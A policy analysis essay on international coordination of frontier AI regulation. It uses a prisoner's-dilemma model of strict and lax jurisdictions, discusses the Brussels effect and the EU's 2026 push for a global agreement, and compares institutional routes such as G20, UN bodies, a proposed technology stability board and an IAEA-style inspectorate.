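Whether governments need an agreement depends on what they would do without one. Suppose two jurisdictions of equal size, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for frontier AI. The scores are invented and stand for everything a government values, including safety, investment and influence. If both are strict, each scores 3. If both are lax, each scores 1 because accidents are more frequent. If only one is lax, it attracts the developers and scores 4, while the strict one loses investment, still suffers from the accidents and scores 0.

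| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and only 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. A is therefore better off being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration would not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking its promise. A and B need a way to detect a breach and a penalty that takes more than 1 point from the offender.

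Now suppose that developers can sell in the strict market only if they comply with its rules. They then gain much less by moving to the lax side, so a jurisdiction gets 2 whether it alone is lax or it alone is strict. If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being strict and 1 by being lax. The same is true for B, so each side now prefers to be strict whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty.

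This result occurs when the payoff from being lax alone is below 3 and the payoff from being strict alone is above 1. If only one of these conditions holds, the outcome is different again.

| Payoff for being lax alone | Payoff for being strict alone | What happens without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Both are lax |
| 2 | 2 | Both are strict |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both are strict if they trust each other, and lax if they don't |
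| 4 | 2 | One is strict and the other lax |

Retaliation could move the EU from the favourable case, with payoffs of 2 and 2, to the one that depends on trust. Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. If his retaliation reduced the payoff for being strict alone by 1.5 points, from 2 to 0.5, A should be strict only if it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will be strict too. Joint tests and shared incident reports would then be valuable because they give each side evidence of what the other is doing. The present relationship between the EU and the US federal government looks most like the case with one strict and one lax side.

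The game leaves out a lot. Real jurisdictions differ in size, and there are more than two. Governments are also divided internally, as the dispute between the US federal government and California over AI laws shows. Market access gives the strict jurisdiction no influence over a model that the developer never sells there. The game also assumes that everyone knows which rules work, so no country in it can learn from another's experiment.

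The game is also played only once. If the two sides in the original game played repeatedly, each could punish a lax partner by becoming lax itself from then on. Both could then stay strict without a treaty, as long as each valued the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But each would have to notice quickly when the other became lax, and a single catastrophe could do more harm than any later punishment would make up for.

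### Convergence on the weakest rule

Aligned rules can be lax. In the game, two jurisdictions with lax rules are perfectly aligned, and one reluctant government can keep an agreement just as lax.

Companies will also try to influence the text. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and prevent a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Developers know the technology best, but if they write the standard, they also decide how hard it is to meet.

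Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, fears that the largest companies will use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He objected when Amodei asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that developers could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as saying that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable for any standard that only a firm with a large legal department can meet.

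A common minimum answers much of this objection, because a government that wants stricter rules can keep them. But governments would still face political pressure, because developers could cite the minimum in every national debate as proof that stricter rules were unnecessary. A low minimum could weaken protection even in countries that were free to exceed it.

### Learning from different rules

Nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI work best. In a few years it may be clear which of California's summaries of internal risks, the Code's outside evaluators and New York's 72-hour reports revealed dangers early, and which mainly produced paperwork. If governments had agreed on a single law in 2023, it would probably have contained little about AI agents and would now be hard to change.

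*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from the history of other international regimes. A central institution can be efficient and politically powerful, but it can also be slow and brittle. In the paper's view, locking in a badly designed institution might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

This is a good argument against uniform duties, but it supports common measurement, because governments can tell whose rules work better only if they count incidents in compatible ways. Trial and error also requires survivable errors, so diverse rules are less attractive for biological weapons than for chatbots.

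### Sovereignty and timing

Governments regard frontier AI as a source of economic and military power, and few want foreigners to decide how they may use it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) see competition between states as one of three obstacles to substantive cooperation, along with dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement about priorities. They therefore recommend strengthening existing institutions and coordinating them better, which they consider more realistic than replacing them.

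Sovereignty helps keep AI policy accountable to voters, even if governments can also use it as an excuse to seek national advantage. Voters can remove a government whose AI policy fails, but they have no direct way to remove the officials of an international body.

Leicht is more pessimistic in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks national interests, political incentives and timing make meaningful international governance in advance "nearly impossible". He wants people working on the subject to focus instead on how governments react once transformative AI systems are in use. The events of 2026 only partly support him. After that summer's incidents, 21 countries asked for mandatory tests before release, so governments can agree on preventive measures in principle. But neither the United States nor China joined them, which is the kind of failure Leicht expects.

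Even if he is right about binding rules, governments can react well only if they have prepared. A contact list or a common format for warnings is much easier to arrange before an attack than during one.

### Is the EU market enough?

Some defenders of the AI Act doubt that the EU needs a global agreement. Companies often apply European rules worldwide because it is simpler than keeping separate versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. She argues that it depends on a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, and companies being unable to avoid the rules by moving or by treating one market differently.

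Frontier AI partly meets these conditions. A developer trains a model once and protects one set of weights, so European demands on testing and security are likely to affect its practice everywhere. But developers can easily treat markets differently at release, by delaying a European launch or using different safeguards in each region. California's law resembles the Code in several respects, but that doesn't prove Europe caused the resemblance.

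The effect also applies only to models on sale, so it doesn't reach models that stay inside an American laboratory, or help the AI Office test a model that the US government has told a developer to withhold. And if the Commission enforced the Act less strictly to avoid tariffs, every country that relied on European rules would lose protection at once. The European market can therefore achieve much of what an agreement would for models sold worldwide, but very little for internal models or for warnings to foreign governments.

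### Four conditions for acting together

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, point out that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every issue needs it. They examine nine policy areas with four conditions that give states a reason to act together:

- cross-border externalities, meaning effects on people in other countries;
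- regulatory arbitrage, when companies can avoid a rule by moving or restructuring;
- uneven capacity, when some governments can't do the work alone;
- interoperability, when rules or technical systems have to work together.

They find strong benefits in five areas: oversight of companies that supply computing power, ways to identify where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and bias.

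Three of the five areas where aligned oversight has strong benefits are central to the AI Office's work: incident monitoring, evaluations and risk management. Incident monitoring has the clearest externalities, because a developer's AI agents may attack a country other than the one where it is based. Uneven capacity matters more for evaluations, since few governments can test a frontier model. Interoperability matters most for risk management, because developers want to use one framework everywhere. The case for aligned oversight is weak for bias in hiring tools, because the harm is mostly local and employment law differs between countries.

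States may not agree to cooperate even where the conditions show they would gain from it. Dennis and colleagues published their paper about a week after Trump's re-election, and American opposition has since become a much larger obstacle. The areas the paper considers are also broad. "Model evaluations", for example, includes both public methods and secret test results.

### Europe's push for a global agreement

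The EU's campaign became more ambitious in the second half of 2026. All UN members held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission department that includes the AI Office, spoke there for the EU and its member states.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries published a joint statement with the Commission. The signatories include Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the statement's three main demands. Companies should test models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports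 of serious incidents. UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so the statement shows considerable demand for oversight but little willingness among the governments best placed to provide it.

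António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly the same week that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). EU leaders then held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Afterwards, Costa said the EU's experience with the AI Act would let it help shape international standards, InfoCom reports. But the leaders were also concerned about competitiveness. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that von der Leyen spoke of mobilising about €30 billion for computing centres and estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty.

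On 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, EU ministers in Brussels called for stronger cooperation on AI safety and for the launch of a global agreement. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises a Politico report, names several of them:

- Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to speak with one voice and initiate the agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models.
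- Anne Le Hénanff of France said Europe should play an important role in shaping safety frameworks.
- Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia stressed a common understanding of new risks, including AI propaganda and autonomous weapons.
- The Polish and German ministers emphasised investment in cyber defence and the need to catch up with the leading developers.

These are different priorities, and the ministers do not seem to have agreed on a text. France had not signed the September statement that von der Leyen signed, which makes Hungary's wish for one voice harder to fulfil. Leaders will return to AI at Alden Biesen in Belgium on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. They could decide there which forum the EU prefers and what it would offer in that forum.

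### The American position after the midterm elections

Trump repeated his opposition to regulation at the UN on 22 September and has said a conspiracy is behind the calls for it, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the Commission hoped a weakened president and a voter backlash against technology companies would make a global agreement more likely. Von der Leyen saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global governance, but said it would take time.

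That caution is justified, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and Congress cannot make him negotiate an agreement. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, and overriding a veto needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Voter surveys linked the Democratic victory partly to AI, but also to data centres, and people who worry about a data centre near their home may have no opinion on an international inspectorate.

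Congress could still increase CAISI's budget, question developers in public hearings, or attach testing requirements to a spending bill that Trump wants to sign. American rules of this kind would narrow the gap with Europe without an international agreement. The AI Office could help by explaining to congressional staff how its procedures have worked.

### The routes on offer

| Route | Status in late 2026 | Power over developers | Role for the AI Office |
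|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and OECD reporting | In operation since 2025 | None; companies report voluntarily | Compare public answers with its own files |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Both active | None | Supply published evidence and technical advice |
| G20 under the UK | British presidency in 2027 | None; members decide by consensus | Draft technical texts for the Commission |
| Technology Stability Board | Canadian proposal | Probably none of its own | Member and reviewer |
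| Body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Idea without a draft treaty | Inspection, if states accept it | Regional inspectorate |
| US-China channel | Announced in September 2026 | None | Indirect contact only |

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they apply it. This gives researchers comparable information from several countries at little cost. However, the companies describe their own conduct and nobody verifies the answers. The AI Office can check the answers against the confidential frameworks it already holds. It could also suggest questions that match the Code of Practice, so that companies can use the same text for both.

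The UN offers the widest membership. Its Scientific Panel assesses evidence, while governments discuss policy in the Global Dialogue. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) also assigns building scientific consensus and setting standards to separate institutions. This separation means scientists don't have to negotiate each finding, but also that nobody has to act on the panel's warnings. The AI Office could give the panel public data from its supervision, such as the number and type of incidents, without sharing any developer's secrets.

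All six major powers missing from the September statement belong to the G20, which makes Britain's presidency the best occasion to bring them together. The G20's declarations are not legally binding, and it decides by consensus, so the United States could block any text. But the group can create lasting institutions. At its 2009 London summit, also chaired by Britain, it set up the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators monitor risks to the global financial system. In a G20 negotiation, the Commission would speak for the EU, and the AI Office could draft definitions of incidents or minimum conditions for tests.

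Canada wants to copy that board for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September, Narcity reports. On 3 December he called it urgent but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to support the proposal in their open letter. Von der Leyen has said Europe will work with countries including Canada on evaluation, early warnings and AI security.

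Solomon has described two rather different bodies. The Financial Stability Board makes recommendations, and its members review how well each of them has carried them out, but it does not inspect banks. Yet he said in September that the new board would evaluate AI models before release. That would require laboratory staff and access to unreleased models, and would duplicate much of the institutes' work. The AI Office would also struggle to send the board confidential files, because an international board is not a foreign regulatory authority under Article 78.

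A board modelled more closely on the Financial Stability Board would suit the Office better. As one of the few members able to enforce its own rules, the Office could report on which measures work and let other members review its supervision. But the Financial Stability Board relies on regulators that can turn its recommendations into domestic rules. Most AI safety institutes can't do this, so a board made up mainly of institutes could agree on good recommendations that nobody carried out.

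The most ambitious proposal is a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such a body could verify compliance, as the September signatories want. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, while model weights are files that someone can copy in minutes, and the same model can design a medicine or a weapon. Large computing centres are easier to find, and Dennis and colleagues see strong benefits in overseeing the companies that run them. Even nuclear inspectors can miss what a state hides, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

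Europe has a useful precedent for the AI Office's role in such a system. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, who share much of the inspection work in the EU with the IAEA. The IAEA uses their findings but draws its own conclusions. The AI Office could similarly inspect developers in Europe while international staff checked its work. This would require a treaty, many more staff, and the consent of the United States and China to inspections of their companies.

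*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less intrusive alternative, an organisation that certifies jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country supervises AI well enough, and members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. This applies the market-access rule of the game to a group of countries. The organisation would examine the quality of the AI Office's supervision, but the Office would still handle its own cases and keep its information confidential. The plan could start without every government taking part, though a trade ban on products that contain American AI would be very costly for Europe as long as it has few models of its own.

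The United States and China are already talking about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. If an AI agent from one country attacked a target in the other, the victim might think the attack was deliberate, so both governments have reason to want quick clarification. They can act faster than a conference of 20 governments, and no global system would work well without them.

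The EU is not part of these talks, and the AI Office has no formal way to use the channel. Two rival governments could also agree to keep an incident secret, even if it affected Europeans. The Commission could ask both governments to pass on warnings that concern third countries, and offer the AI Office as the technical contact. The Commission has some influence with both because American and Chinese developers sell their models in Europe and have to answer the Office's questions about them.
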